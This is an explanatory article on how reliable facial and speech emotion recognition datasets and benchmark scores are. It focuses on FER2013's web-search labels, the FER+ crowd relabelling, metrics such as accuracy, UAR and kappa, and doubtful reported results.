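# How reliable are facial and speech emotion recognition datasets and models?

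## The task, the labels and the scores

Emotion recognition models sort a photo of a face or a clip of speech into one of a few categories, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Researchers train a model on labeled examples, then score it by how often its prediction matches the label on examples it wasn't trained on. They often use five public datasets: FER2013 for faces, and CREMA-D, RAVDESS, TESS and SAVEE for acted speech.

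Photos in FER2013, a dataset introduced in a machine learning contest, are grayscale squares of 48 by 48 pixels (Goodfellow, Erhan et al., *Challenges in Representation Learning*, 2013). The model therefore receives 2,304 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. It returns seven scores that add up to one, one per emotion category, for example 0.55 for fear, 0.30 for surprise and 0.15 spread over the other five. The software reports fear, the category with the highest score, and in most uses discards the other scores. The input doesn't include what happened a second before the photo or who else was in the room.

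Speech emotion recognition works the same way with a longer input. In one RAVDESS clip an actor says "Kids are talking by the door" in a fearful voice, and the file holds 48,000 measurements for every second of sound. Older systems first condense these into a list of features. The baseline on the *Subjective evaluation* page of the University of Surrey's Centre for Vision, Speech and Signal Processing (CVSSP), which recorded SAVEE, started from 106 features covering pitch, energy, duration and the spectrum of the voice. Newer systems pass the sound through a large network already trained on unlabelled speech and train a small classifier on its output, as in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026). The final output is again a short list of numbers, eight for RAVDESS, which adds "calm" to the seven categories above.

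The categories go back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed with Wallace Friesen that people everywhere recognise a small set of basic emotions from the face: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, trace the whole field to that work, and CVSSP's *Corpus design* page cites Ekman's cross-cultural studies as the reason for SAVEE's six emotions. Dataset builders then added neutral. Some psychologists reject the idea that emotions come in separate kinds. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, acknowledge the criticism and keep the categories as "a practical choice". A classifier trained on these categories must assign every input to one of them. Boredom isn't included, so the classifier labels a bored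 face as neutral, sad or whichever other category the face most resembles.

### What a label stands for

A label can record intended, perceived or felt emotion, and these often differ. Intended emotion is what a researcher told an actor to express. Perceived emotion is what viewers or listeners say they recognise. Felt emotion is what the person in the recording experienced.

Suppose a researcher asks an actor to say "Dogs are sitting by the door" fearfully. The actor is bored by the fortieth take, but their voice drops and wavers, and four of five listeners label the clip as sad. The intended emotion is fear, the perceived emotion is sadness and the felt emotion is boredom. A model that outputs "fear" for this clip matches the intended emotion but not the perceived one. No output could match the felt emotion, because boredom is not one of the available labels.

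The same difference appears in real recordings. In Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus, 431 speakers acted seven emotions and five listeners judged each of the 6,902 clips. Giordano and colleagues found that 66.4 percent of the single judgements matched the emotion the speaker meant to act. When they used the most common of the five answers for each clip, the match rose to 79.1 percent. The listeners and clips were the same in both cases, so a figure for "human accuracy" means little unless we know whether it describes one listener or a panel. It also helps to know what counted as correct. In the RAVDESS tests, Livingstone and Russo counted an answer as correct when it matched the actor's intention, so their figure compares perceived with intended emotion.

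Felt emotion is harder to check because someone has to ask the speaker. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used 273 English monologues whose speakers had rated their own state straight afterwards. The speakers' and observers' ratings did not agree on how calm or excited the speaker was (−0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on how negative or positive the speaker felt was 0.30.

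None of the five datasets records felt emotion. RAVDESS comes closest, since Livingstone and Russo told their actors to experience the emotion physically and mentally, and later had raters judge how genuine each clip seemed. But those ratings record what the raters perceived, not what the actors felt. *Modelling Emotions in Face-to-Face Setting* (2025) uses "felt" differently, to refer to the state of the observer rather than the person observed.

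The table shows where the labels of the five datasets come from. Its figures come from the datasets' creators: Goodfellow and colleagues for FER2013; Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *CREMA-D*; Livingstone and Russo for RAVDESS; Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller (2010), in *Toronto emotional speech set (TESS)*; and CVSSP for SAVEE. CVSSP's *Publications* page dates the first SAVEE paper to 2008.

| Dataset | Medium | Year | Items | People | Origin of the label |
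|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 | Photos of faces | 2013 | 35,887 | Unknown | Web search keyword, after people removed misfits |
| CREMA-D | Speech with video | 2014 | 7,442 | 91 | Intended emotion; raters' votes also available |
| RAVDESS | Speech and song with video | 2018 | 7,356 files, of which 1,440 are sound-only speech | 24 | Intended emotion; raters' answers also available |
| TESS | Speech, sound only | 2010 | 2,800 | 2 | Intended emotion |
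| SAVEE | Speech with video | 2008 | 480 | 4 | Intended emotion |

FER2013 fits the scheme least well. Any instructions given to the people in its photos are unknown, and each label began as a search term such as "enraged". The labels are closest to perceived emotion, though the people who vetted the images had a strong hint about the expected answer.

### Wrong labels and divided opinions

Label noise means labels that are wrong by the dataset's own standard, such as a plainly smiling face in the "sad" folder. Label ambiguity means that careful people disagree, so no single label is clearly right, as when half of the viewers see fear in wide eyes and an open mouth and half see surprise. A second careful look corrects noisy labels, but for ambiguous examples, more raters would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

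Both lead raters to give different answers, and it takes some work to tell which is the cause. The dissertation *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) lists several causes of disagreement, including lack of interest in the job, which creates noise, and differences in background that lead raters to interpret the same voice differently. It argues that a recognition system should make use of the differences in interpretation, which are not noise.

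In the Emozionalmente corpus, disagreement among listeners looks much more like ambiguity than noise. If carelessness or bad audio caused most of it, removing the bad material should reduce it, and the errors should be scattered across categories. But when Giordano and colleagues dropped every judgement flagged for poor sound, agreement rose only from 0.476 to 0.501, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The errors were also concentrated in a few pairs of emotions. Seven categories can form 21 pairs, yet three of them (fear with sadness, joy with surprise, disgust with sadness) made up 582 of the roughly 1,450 clips on which the panel's answer differed from the acted emotion.

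Most datasets nevertheless attach one category to each item, which hides disagreement among raters. The alternative is a label distribution, the share of raters who chose each category. In an example from *VoxEmo* (2026), one of five raters chooses neutral, two choose angry, two choose sad and nobody chooses happy, which gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. A single label would require an arbitrary choice between angry and sad, and a model that predicted the other one would be marked wrong. Giordano and colleagues found that their models matched the listeners' most popular answer on 92.3 percent of the test clips where all five listeners agreed, and on 48.4 percent of the clips where the vote was tied.

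If an acted corpus labels each clip with the emotion the actor was asked to express, the labels are correct as long as no files are mixed up. The label "fear" is then correct even if no listener hears fear in the clip, and a model that classifies the clip as listeners do will be marked wrong.

### How the scores work

Almost every score is calculated from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model chose each category for each true label. The "true" label is just the one listed in the dataset. The invented matrix below covers 100 speech clips, of which 60 are labeled happy, 30 angry and 10 fear.

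| Label | Model chose happy | Model chose angry | Model chose fear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 54 | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| Angry | 8 | 18 | 4 | 30 |
| Fear | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 64 | 27 | 9 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's category matches the label. The matches lie on the diagonal and total 54 + 18 + 3 = 75 out of 100, so accuracy is 75 percent.

Chance level is the score expected from guessing. Guessing evenly among three categories would score 33.3 percent, and among the eight in RAVDESS, 12.5 percent. But a program that always answered "happy" would score 60 percent on this test. The model's 75 percent is 15 points better than that, which is much less impressive than its 42-point lead over even guessing. In FER2013, even guessing scores about 14 percent and always answering "happiness" scores 25 percent.

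Recall is the share of items with a given label that the model puts in that category, calculated along a row: 54/60 = 90 percent for happy, 18/30 = 60 percent for angry, and 3/10 = 30 percent for fear. Precision is the share of items the model puts in a category that have that label, calculated down a column: 54/64 = 84 percent for happy, 18/27 = 67 percent for angry, and 3/9 = 33 percent for fear. The model therefore misses seven in ten fearful callers, which matters to someone trying to find them all, and two in three of its "fear" alerts are false, which matters to someone who has just received one. Some papers combine recall and precision into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.32 for fear.

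Unweighted average recall, or UAR, is the mean of the recalls of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. In the example it is (90 + 60 + 30)/3 = 60 percent, fifteen points below the accuracy. Accuracy is higher because it weights each recall by how common the label is, and most clips in this test set are happy ones, which the model recognizes well. With equal numbers of each label and the same recalls, accuracy would also be 60 percent. Always answering "happy" gives 60 percent accuracy but a UAR of 33.3 percent. Georgiou and colleagues note that papers also report UAR as "mean accuracy", which makes it easy to confuse with ordinary accuracy.

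Kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Let two people sort 100 clips into angry and neutral. Both choose neutral for 70 clips and both choose angry for 10. They split on the other 20, ten in each direction. They agree on 80 percent. However, each of them chooses neutral 80 percent of the time, so two people who answered at random in those proportions would both land on neutral in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of cases and both on angry in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. Chance alone yields 68 percent agreement. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

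kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

On the conventional scale that Livingstone and Russo use, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". If both raters had used each category half the time, the same 80 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two sets of answers. Fleiss' kappa can handle more, such as the ten ratings per clip in RAVDESS.

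A high kappa shows that raters agree, not that a label is correct. If ten listeners all hear sadness in a clip labelled "fear", they agree perfectly with each other but disagree with the dataset. Giordano and colleagues make the general point that reliability describes how consistently raters answer and leaves open which question a model should answer.

Scores between 60 and 80 percent are common on the five datasets. The winner of the 2013 contest matched 71.2 percent of FER2013's test labels, and CVSSP's baseline for SAVEE matched 61 percent from sound alone on speakers outside its training data. The FER2013 score measures agreement with vetted search keywords, and the SAVEE score measures agreement with the instructions given to four men at the University of Surrey. Neither score directly measures how well a model recognizes the emotions of people outside these datasets.

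## How FER2013 was collected, labelled and scored

FER2013 was first used in one of three machine learning competitions that Goodfellow and colleagues ran for a 2013 workshop. They wanted faces that no competitor had seen, so that nobody could have tuned a model to the test images beforehand. Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville built the dataset from web images as part of a larger project. Most of its known faults can be traced to specific steps in their procedure.

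### From a search term to a label

Carrier and Courville started with 184 emotion-related keywords, of which Goodfellow and colleagues give only two examples, "blissful" and "enraged". To find a wider range of people, the collectors combined the keywords with words for gender, age or ethnicity, producing nearly 600 search strings for Google's image search. Each label therefore began as a guess that the person in the picture showed the emotion in the search string. The guess can easily be wrong, since a search for enraged men might return a calm politician from an article about enraged voters. Even when the expression matches, it may be posed, as in a stock photo of a model pretending to be furious. Albanie and Vedaldi (2016), in *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV*, list FER2013's expressions as "mixed", whereas they list other datasets as purely acted or purely spontaneous. They also suspect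 that the searches favoured typical examples of each expression.

The collectors kept the first 1,000 images for each search string, up to 600,000 candidates. Because many strings differed only in a word for age or gender, the same photo could appear in the results several times. Goodfellow and colleagues write that people later removed "some duplicate images". Any that remained could have been in both the training and test sets, which would make the test slightly too easy.

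Software from OpenCV, a free image-processing library, then drew a box around each face. Such software sometimes detects a face where there is none or misplaces the box. In a photo of two people, it may box one person when the search term fits the other. Human checkers were meant to catch these errors but missed some. *Facial Expression Recognition Using Residual Masking Network* (2026) reports that some images have no face or are badly cropped, and *VAD-Net* (2025) describes deleting the faceless images before adding new ratings. *Real-Time Facial Expression Emoji Masking with Convolutional Neural Networks and Homography* (2020) treats babies, cartoons and watermarked pictures as possible sources of noise.

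The human checkers rejected wrongly labelled images and corrected the cropping. They only had to decide whether each image's search term was wrong, which is a much easier test for a label to pass than having checkers choose one of seven emotions for the face. If viewers were split between fear and surprise, the face would pass under either "frightened" or "surprised", since neither word is plainly wrong.

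Goodfellow and colleagues don't say how many checkers there were, who they were, what instructions they had, how many images they rejected or whether two of them ever judged the same image. Without two judgements per image, nobody can calculate how well the checkers agreed. Among later papers, *FEA-SLT* (2026) attributes the labels to crowdsourcing, while *Label quality in AffectNet* (Kim and Wallraven, 2021) attributes them to a single annotator. Neither description fits the original process, in which several people removed mistakes from the results of a web search.

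The collectors shrank the images to 48 by 48 pixels and converted them to grey only after the checkers had approved them, so the checkers judged a better picture than any model receives. Fine lines around the eyes or a slightly wrinkled nose can vanish at that size, so a label may have been right for the original photo but impossible to recover from the stored one. Goodfellow and colleagues evidently knew the originals were valuable, because they advise other contest organisers to decide whether competitors may search the web for higher-resolution versions.

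Finally, Mehdi Mirza and Ian Goodfellow selected a subset of the images for the contest and mapped the fine-grained keywords to the seven categories of an older collection, the Toronto Face Database. "Enraged" clearly belongs under anger, but if "ashamed" was on the list, someone had to decide whether shame counts as sadness. That decision would have applied to every image found under the word, even though the checkers had only approved the faces as "ashamed", not as sad. Goodfellow and colleagues don't publish the mapping or mention checking the images again afterwards.

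This left 35,887 images, spread very unevenly over the categories. The standard split has 28,709 training images and two test sets of 3,589 each, called public and private. In describing another contest at the workshop, Goodfellow and colleagues explain why it had two test sets. Teams in that contest could submit predictions for the public set twice a day and see their accuracy, which made it "a sort of validation set", meaning data used to compare versions of a model during development. Accuracy on the private set decided the winner and stayed secret until the contest ended.

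### How often people match the labels

Goodfellow also ran small-scale experiments on human performance, in which people matched the FER2013 label 65±5 percent of the time. For comparison, he took 1,500 photos of members of LISA, a machine learning laboratory in Montreal, acting out the seven expressions. People scored 68±5 percent on those photos.

The contest report contains nothing else about these raters, so we don't know how many took part, how many images each saw, or whether they practised first. If they came from the same laboratory, they would have been judging their colleagues' faces in the second experiment. The report also doesn't explain the "±5", which could be the spread between raters or the uncertainty of the average.

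Goodfellow and colleagues conclude from the two scores that any label errors in FER2013 "do not make the task significantly harder" for a human. The scores are weak evidence for this. If the ±5 is a margin of error, FER2013 could be up to 13 points harder than the acted photos or up to 7 points easier. The two sets also differ in more than label errors. The acted photos have no wrong labels, because the label is the intended emotion, but Goodfellow and colleagues admit that the computer scientists may have been poor actors. If people would read 80 percent of the FER2013 faces correctly and a fifth of the labels were wrong, people would match about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the labels, which is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues measured.

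The 65 percent is how often raters matched the labels, so it doesn't mean that 35 percent of the labels are wrong. When a rater answers "surprise" and the label is "fear", the rater may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the face may support both, and the score counts all three cases as a miss. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016), which introduced a relabelled version of the dataset, calls the label accuracy "not very high", but Goodfellow and colleagues never measured it.

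Some later papers also give the wrong figure for human accuracy. *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pramerdorfer and Kampel, 2016) cites the contest report for a human accuracy of about 65.5 percent, and *Facial Emotion Recognition* (Khaireddin and Chen, 2021) uses the same figure. In the contest report, 65.5 percent is the score of a group of barely trained neural networks, described below, so these papers compare their models with other models rather than with people.

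Albanie and Vedaldi ran a better documented test. They drew 500 random faces from the public test set, split them into five batches and gave each batch to a separate group, so every face received at least four answers. Most of the annotators weren't computer vision experts. To motivate them, the researchers had them guess the dataset's label in a game with a running score and a leaderboard, which they found improved results significantly. The annotators matched only 58.2 percent of the labels, with a spread of 8 points between people. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.574, which is "moderate" on the usual scale.

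The 58.2 percent figure is probably the more useful estimate of an ordinary person's accuracy, since we know how Albanie and Vedaldi obtained it. It doesn't contradict Goodfellow's 65 percent, because some of Albanie and Vedaldi's annotators reached that level.

### The contest

Fifty-six teams submitted predictions for the final test. Yichuan Tang won the $350 first prize with 71.2 percent on the private test set, and the next three teams scored 69.3, 68.8 and 67.5 percent. The top three all used convolutional neural networks, which learn small visual patterns from the training images and combine them into larger ones. The fourth team used features designed by hand.

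James Bergstra, another of the report's authors, tested networks that did almost no learning. Training normally adjusts every layer, but Bergstra trained only the last one, which turns the network's patterns into a choice of emotion, and used a search program to choose the general settings. The best network scored 60 percent, and a group of networks scored 65.5 percent when their predictions were combined. Only four of the 56 teams scored higher than the group, though Bergstra presented it after the contest had closed.

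So a system that hadn't learned its visual patterns from faces matched the human score. I take this mainly as a sign that matching these labels is a poor measure of people's ability to read faces, though it may also reflect well on the networks.

### Scores since the contest

Later researchers raised the score mainly by combining several networks, using images from outside FER2013, and improving the design of single networks. To separate these effects, Pramerdorfer and Kampel retrained the networks from six earlier papers under identical conditions. Most scored lower than originally reported, mainly because Pramerdorfer and Kampel tested each network alone instead of combining the predictions of several. They then combined modern networks of their own and reached 75.2 percent without outside images.

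The images a network learns from outside FER2013 can affect its score more than its design does. When Albanie and Vedaldi trained AlexNet, an older network, on FER2013, it scored 63.3 percent if it had first learned to recognise everyday objects and 71.4 percent if it had first learned to tell people's faces apart. That eight-point gain is larger than the gap between the contest winner and the best network in *EmoNeXt* (El Boudouri and Bohi, 2025), which scored 76.1 percent. In *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning*, Khanzada, Bai and Celepcikay (2020) reported a smaller gain, from 74.8 to 75.8 percent, when they added two sets of posed photos to the training data for their group of networks.

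Claims to have used no extra data also need checking. Khaireddin and Chen reported 73.28 percent for a single network trained on FER2013 alone. This is true, but they added the dataset's 3,589 validation images for the last round of training. Without them, their best result was 73.11 percent.

*ResEmoteNet* (Roy, Kathania and colleagues, 2024) has the highest score for a single network trained on the original images, at 79.79 percent. All scores in the table are for the 3,589 private test images.

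| Source | Accuracy (%) | Networks | Images from outside FER2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, contest winner | 71.2 | Several | None |
| Albanie and Vedaldi | 72.9 | One | Faces labelled by identity |
| Pramerdorfer and Kampel | 75.2 | Several | None |
| Khanzada and colleagues | 75.8 | Seven | Faces labelled by identity; posed expressions |
| Khaireddin and Chen | 73.3 | One | None |
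| Roy and colleagues, ResEmoteNet | 79.8 | One | None mentioned |
| El Boudouri and Bohi | 76.1 | One | Everyday objects |

Roy and colleagues' ResEmoteNet paper lists 416 disgust images and 55 surprise images in the test set, while El Boudouri and Bohi list 55 and 416. The counts for happiness and sadness are also swapped, as are those for fear and neutral. This is probably an error in the table, because a model tested against swapped labels would have scored very badly. *Mini-ResEmoteNet* (Murtada, Abdelrhman and Attia, 2025), which reports training a smaller copy of the network to about 76.4 percent, repeats the swapped counts.

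The reported accuracy of 79.79 percent also doesn't match the model's scores for each emotion. *Improvement in Facial Emotion Recognition using Synthetic Data Generated by Diffusion Model* (Roy, Kathania and Sharma, 2024) gives those scores, which range from 70 percent for fear to 89 percent for happiness. Weighting them by El Boudouri and Bohi's counts gives 78.4 percent, which rounding could raise to 78.9 at most.

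In the same paper, Roy, Kathania and Sharma report a jump to 96.47 percent. They used an image generator to make faces from prompts such as "A man's face with surprise emotion", until the training set had 15,000 images per emotion, and they state that the test set stayed the same. More examples of rare emotions could plausibly help a little, but a score of 96 percent requires matching nearly every label in the test set, including wrong ones and ones on which people are split. Generated faces are labelled with the emotion in the prompt, so they can't teach a model which real photos a search engine mislabelled in 2013. The jump would make sense if test images, or near copies, had got into the training data, although nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Until someone reproduces the result after checking for overlap between the training and test sets, it shouldn't count as the state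 of the art.

Small improvements in accuracy may also be due to chance. One percentage point is about 36 test images, and a score near 76 percent on 3,589 images has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. El Boudouri and Bohi beat the previous best in their comparison by 0.15 points, or about five images. If two equally good models differed on 400 images, with one right and the other wrong each time, one could easily finish 20 images ahead by luck.

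Researchers have also been reusing the same 3,589 test images for thirteen years, and *Learning All-in-One Face Analysis Model from Unlabeled Video* (November 2026) still uses them. Goodfellow and colleagues created FER2013 to avoid a benchmark that people had tuned their methods to, but it has since become such a benchmark.

### Which images are in the test

Some papers test on the public and private sets combined, a total of 7,178 images. *ExpressNet-MoE* (Banerjee, Gothwal and Biswas, 2025) reports 64.66 percent accuracy on a test set of that size, and *FEA-SLT* uses the same split. Papers that use a different test set also call their data FER2013, so comparing two accuracies requires checking how many images each was tested on.

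The two halves aren't equally hard, since all eight models that Albanie and Vedaldi scored on both did better on the private set, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Scores on the combined halves would have been roughly 0.4 to 1.7 points lower than the private scores. A difference that size can reverse the order of two close competitors, but it explains little of the gap between 64.66 percent and the scores in the table.

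Using all 7,178 images for testing also leaves no official validation set. To decide when to stop training, researchers must then hold back some training images, as *Facial Emotion Recognition on FER-2013 using an EfficientNetB2-Based Approach* (2026) does with 12.5 percent of them. Deciding when to stop by the test score instead would inflate the result.

Some recent scores are well below the top of the range. Galkaduwa (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Handcrafted Feature Learning and Convolutional Neural Networks*, got 51.6 percent from a small network and 44.0 percent from a method based on image edges. A method based on texture scored 25.0 percent, the same as labelling every image "happiness".

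### Why a higher score than people isn't better emotion reading

Khanzada and colleagues write that their models "exceeded human-level accuracy", with 75.8 percent against the 65 percent Goodfellow reported for humans. The two tasks were not quite the same, because the model was trained on tens of thousands of labelled FER2013 images, while human raters rely on their general experience with faces and don't know how this dataset separates one emotion from another.

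Knowing the label proportions helps a lot when faces are ambiguous. Suppose 100 faces have wide eyes and open mouths, 60 are labelled "fear" and 40 "surprise", and nothing visible separates the two groups. A model that has learned the proportions predicts "fear" every time and gets 60 right. People who find both labels equally likely and split their answers evenly get about 50 right. The model scores about ten points higher without detecting anything in the faces that the people missed. It can also learn that only about 1.5 percent of the images are labelled disgust, and so rarely predict that label.

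The comparison is also between a group of networks and individual people. Khanzada and colleagues' best single network scored 73.2 percent, and seven networks voting together scored 75.8 percent. Voting helps people too, as it did for the listeners to the Italian speech recordings described earlier. Neither Goodfellow nor Albanie and Vedaldi report how well a panel's majority answer matches the FER2013 labels, so the fairer comparison, between a group of networks and a group of people, is missing.

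Khanzada and colleagues found limits in the labels when they examined their model's errors. On one photo labelled "fear", from a small set they had collected themselves, the model gave 29 percent to anger, 28 percent to fear and 26 percent to sadness, and they note that people made similar mistakes on it. They also show FER2013 images for which two labels seem possible. On such images, accuracy mostly measures agreement with the search term that found the photo.

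## What relabelling FER2013 showed about its errors

In 2016 Emad Barsoum and three colleagues at Microsoft Research had crowdworkers relabel all of FER2013, with ten people judging each image. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* describes the new labels, which were published as FER+. The crowdworkers had to pick one of eight emotions for every face, the usual seven plus contempt, whereas the original checkers only had to reject search terms that were plainly wrong.

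### Ten votes per face

Barsoum and colleagues at first stopped collecting answers for an image once two taggers agreed, but they found the quality unsatisfactory. If 60 percent of people read a face as fear and 40 percent as surprise, that rule labels it "surprise" about 35 percent of the time. With the ten taggers they used instead, surprise wins outright about 17 percent of the time and ties about 20 percent. At the one to two US cents they give as the usual price of a label, ten labels per image would cost only $3,600 to $7,200 for the whole dataset. They used test questions with known answers to catch careless workers.

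The label file of *FER+* also counts votes for "unknown" and "not a face". UCLA Deep Vision (2025), a student project, reports that FER+ removed 177 images with no face or a hidden face. These are 0.5 percent of the dataset, so the faceless images that later papers criticize can account for about half a percentage point of a model's accuracy.

To see how many taggers an image needs, Barsoum and colleagues took 10,000 random images and treated the majority answer of all ten taggers as correct. They then checked how often the majority answer of a smaller group matched it. With three taggers it matched 46 percent of the time, with five about 67 percent and with seven more than 80 percent.

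These figures make the smaller groups look more reliable than they are, because their members also voted in the ten-person majority. If fear leads by four votes after seven taggers, the last three can't change the winner. Ten taggers would match the reference every time even if they all answered at random. So the figures measure how quickly a vote of ten settles, not whether ten new people would choose the same winner. The 46 percent for three taggers is also oddly low. The chance that one randomly picked tagger chose the winner equals the winner's share of the votes, and three taggers should do at least that well. Barsoum and colleagues don't explain how they counted groups with no majority, and their method may have lowered the figure.

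Researchers also need a rule for turning ten votes into one test label. *ferplus_dataset.py*, a public script for loading FER+, has a filter apparently modelled on Microsoft's training code. It deletes every category that got a single vote. Then it drops the image if "unknown" or "not a face" wins, if more than two categories tie for first place, or if the winners hold no more than half of the remaining votes. As a result, the script can keep a face whose votes are more scattered than those of a face it drops. For example, it drops a face with five votes for fear, three for surprise and two for sadness, because five is exactly half of ten. If one of the two sadness votes had gone to anger, the script would delete both single votes and keep the face, because fear would have five of the remaining eight votes.

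Leaving out faces that annotators disagree about raises scores. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) uses DFEW, a set of 16,372 film clips with ten votes each. In 26 percent of the clips no emotion got six votes, and the standard test excludes those clips. On the remaining clips, a model trained on DFEW reached an unweighted average recall of 82.4 percent where all ten annotators agreed and 51.8 percent where only six did.

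The higher scores on FER+ don't come from corrected labels alone. Kim and Wallraven compare 89.75 percent on FER+ with 70.22 percent on FER2013 and credit the new labels for the difference, but they don't say that the same model produced both figures or that the test images were the same. The test sets do vary. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested on 3,563 of the full set's 3,589 images and got 85.7 percent by combining five networks. The public script tests on FER2013's public test half, whereas Microsoft's instructions use the private half.

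### Four ways to train on the votes

Barsoum and colleagues then asked whether a network learns more from the full set of votes than from the winner alone. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. Let p_k be the share of taggers who chose category k and q_k the score the network gives that category. The four methods differ only in the loss for each image:

- Majority voting: −log q_w, where w is the category with the most votes.
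- Multi-label learning: −log of the highest q_k among the categories that more than 30 percent of taggers chose.
- Probabilistic label drawing: −log q_d, where d is a category drawn at random, with probabilities p_k, each time the network sees the image.
- Cross-entropy: −Σ p_k log q_k, summed over all eight categories.

Suppose six taggers chose fear for a face and four chose surprise. The table gives the loss for three possible outputs, using natural logarithms.

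| Network's scores | Majority voting | Multi-label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear 0.60, surprise 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Fear 0.98, surprise 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.58 |
| Fear 0.02, surprise 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 2.36 |

Majority voting pushes the network towards complete certainty about fear, although four people saw something else. Multi-label learning allows the network to be certain about either emotion. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's scores equal the vote shares. Label drawing has the same target but is noisier. For the first row, its loss is 0.51 on six draws out of ten and 0.92 on the other four, which averages 0.67.

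Barsoum and colleagues trained the same network five times with each method. Label drawing and cross-entropy both beat majority voting by more than one percentage point. The gap between those two was within the variation from run to run, as one would expect, since they have the same target on average. Multi-label learning did worse than both, which surprised the researchers. They suspected the reason was the test, which counts only the majority emotion as correct. The last row of the table fits that explanation, since the multi-label loss there is almost zero for an answer that the test counts as wrong.

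The researchers' significance test (a t-value of about 3.1) accounts for variation from the network's random starting point, but not from the choice of test images, because every run used the same ones. Still, the finding has held up in speech. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* found that training on vote shares gave better results than training on single labels in 17 of 18 cases.

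### The emotions the network still missed

The best network's confusion matrix shows large differences between emotions that its overall accuracy doesn't show. Recall was 94 percent for happiness, 52 percent for fear, 26 percent for disgust and 4 percent for contempt. The network labelled 29 percent of the fear images as surprise and 58 percent of the disgust images as anger. Georgiou and colleagues say that the similarity between fear and surprise, and between anger and disgust, makes label noise worse.

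Barsoum and colleagues write that the network did well on most emotions except disgust and contempt, and blame the small number of training examples. But it also missed almost half the fear images. The percentages fit a test in which the network got five of 19 disgust images and one of 24 contempt images right. With so few images, the recall estimates for these two emotions are imprecise. Five out of 19, for example, is compatible with a true recall of about 12 to 49 percent.

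The fear row of the matrix fits 92 test images. *Towards a Better Performance in Facial Expression Recognition* (Mejia-Escobar, Cazorla and Martinez-Martin, 2023) counts 5,121 fear images in the original FER2013, 14 percent of the total. At that rate, a test set of 3,589 images would have about 510. So roughly 420 test images, 12 percent of the set, lost the label "fear", either because the taggers preferred another emotion or their votes were too divided to count. Barsoum and colleagues show examples of changed labels but don't report how many changed, so this is only a rough minimum for one category.

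Not all 420 labels were necessarily mistakes. The original checkers saw the photos at full size, where a frightened expression may have been clear, while the taggers presumably saw the stored 48 by 48 pixel versions. The taggers' labels are the fairer target for a model that also receives the small versions.

### Whether a minority vote is a mistake

The FER+ filter deletes single votes as outliers, on the assumption that a lone dissenter among ten annotators made a mistake. Kawamura, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation*, similarly assume that each clip has one true but unknown label, and they treat some votes as correct and the rest as errors. Inoshita and Ueno instead treat disagreement as label ambiguity.

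Inoshita and Ueno's experiment supports their view fairly well. They trained five networks on FER+ majority labels, without the vote splits. For each test face, they measured uncertainty as how widely each network spread its scores over the categories, averaged across the networks. This uncertainty rose with the taggers' disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean that both put the faces in the same order. If minority votes came only from bored workers clicking at random, there would be no reason for the networks' uncertainty to be higher on the same faces. Bad cropping or blur could explain part of the correlation, though, since it would make faces harder for both people and networks to classify.

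Pandey and colleagues checked whether a model's wrong answers match the minority votes for the same clip. A model that often confuses neutral with sad will sometimes match a minority vote for sadness by chance. To account for this, they shuffled each model's wrong answers among clips with the same majority emotion and the same number of majority votes, then counted the matches again. For Qwen3-VL, a general image and text model they trained further on DFEW, 69 percent of the errors on disputed clips matched a minority vote, compared with 41 percent after shuffling. On clips where nine of ten annotators agreed, 45 percent of its errors matched the tenth annotator's vote, compared with 26 percent after shuffling.

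So a single vote in ten, which the FER+ filter discards, carries some information about the clip. The vote may still be wrong, since the same camera angle can mislead both a model and a human. Over the whole test, the model gave the majority's answer on 75.4 percent of clips and an answer that only a minority of annotators chose on 15.7 percent. On the other 8.9 percent, it gave an answer that no annotator chose or gave no answer. Ordinary accuracy counts the last two groups as equally wrong.

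### Later attempts to clean the labels

*VAD-Net* replaced FER2013's categories with ratings from −2 to 2 for valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how activated the person is) and dominance (how much in control the person is). Students rated the images, and the researchers found dominance the hardest to judge. They removed the faceless images and those with ratings that weren't consistent enough, leaving 18,262 images, about half of FER2013. Only 1,588 of the 3,589 images in the private test set remain.

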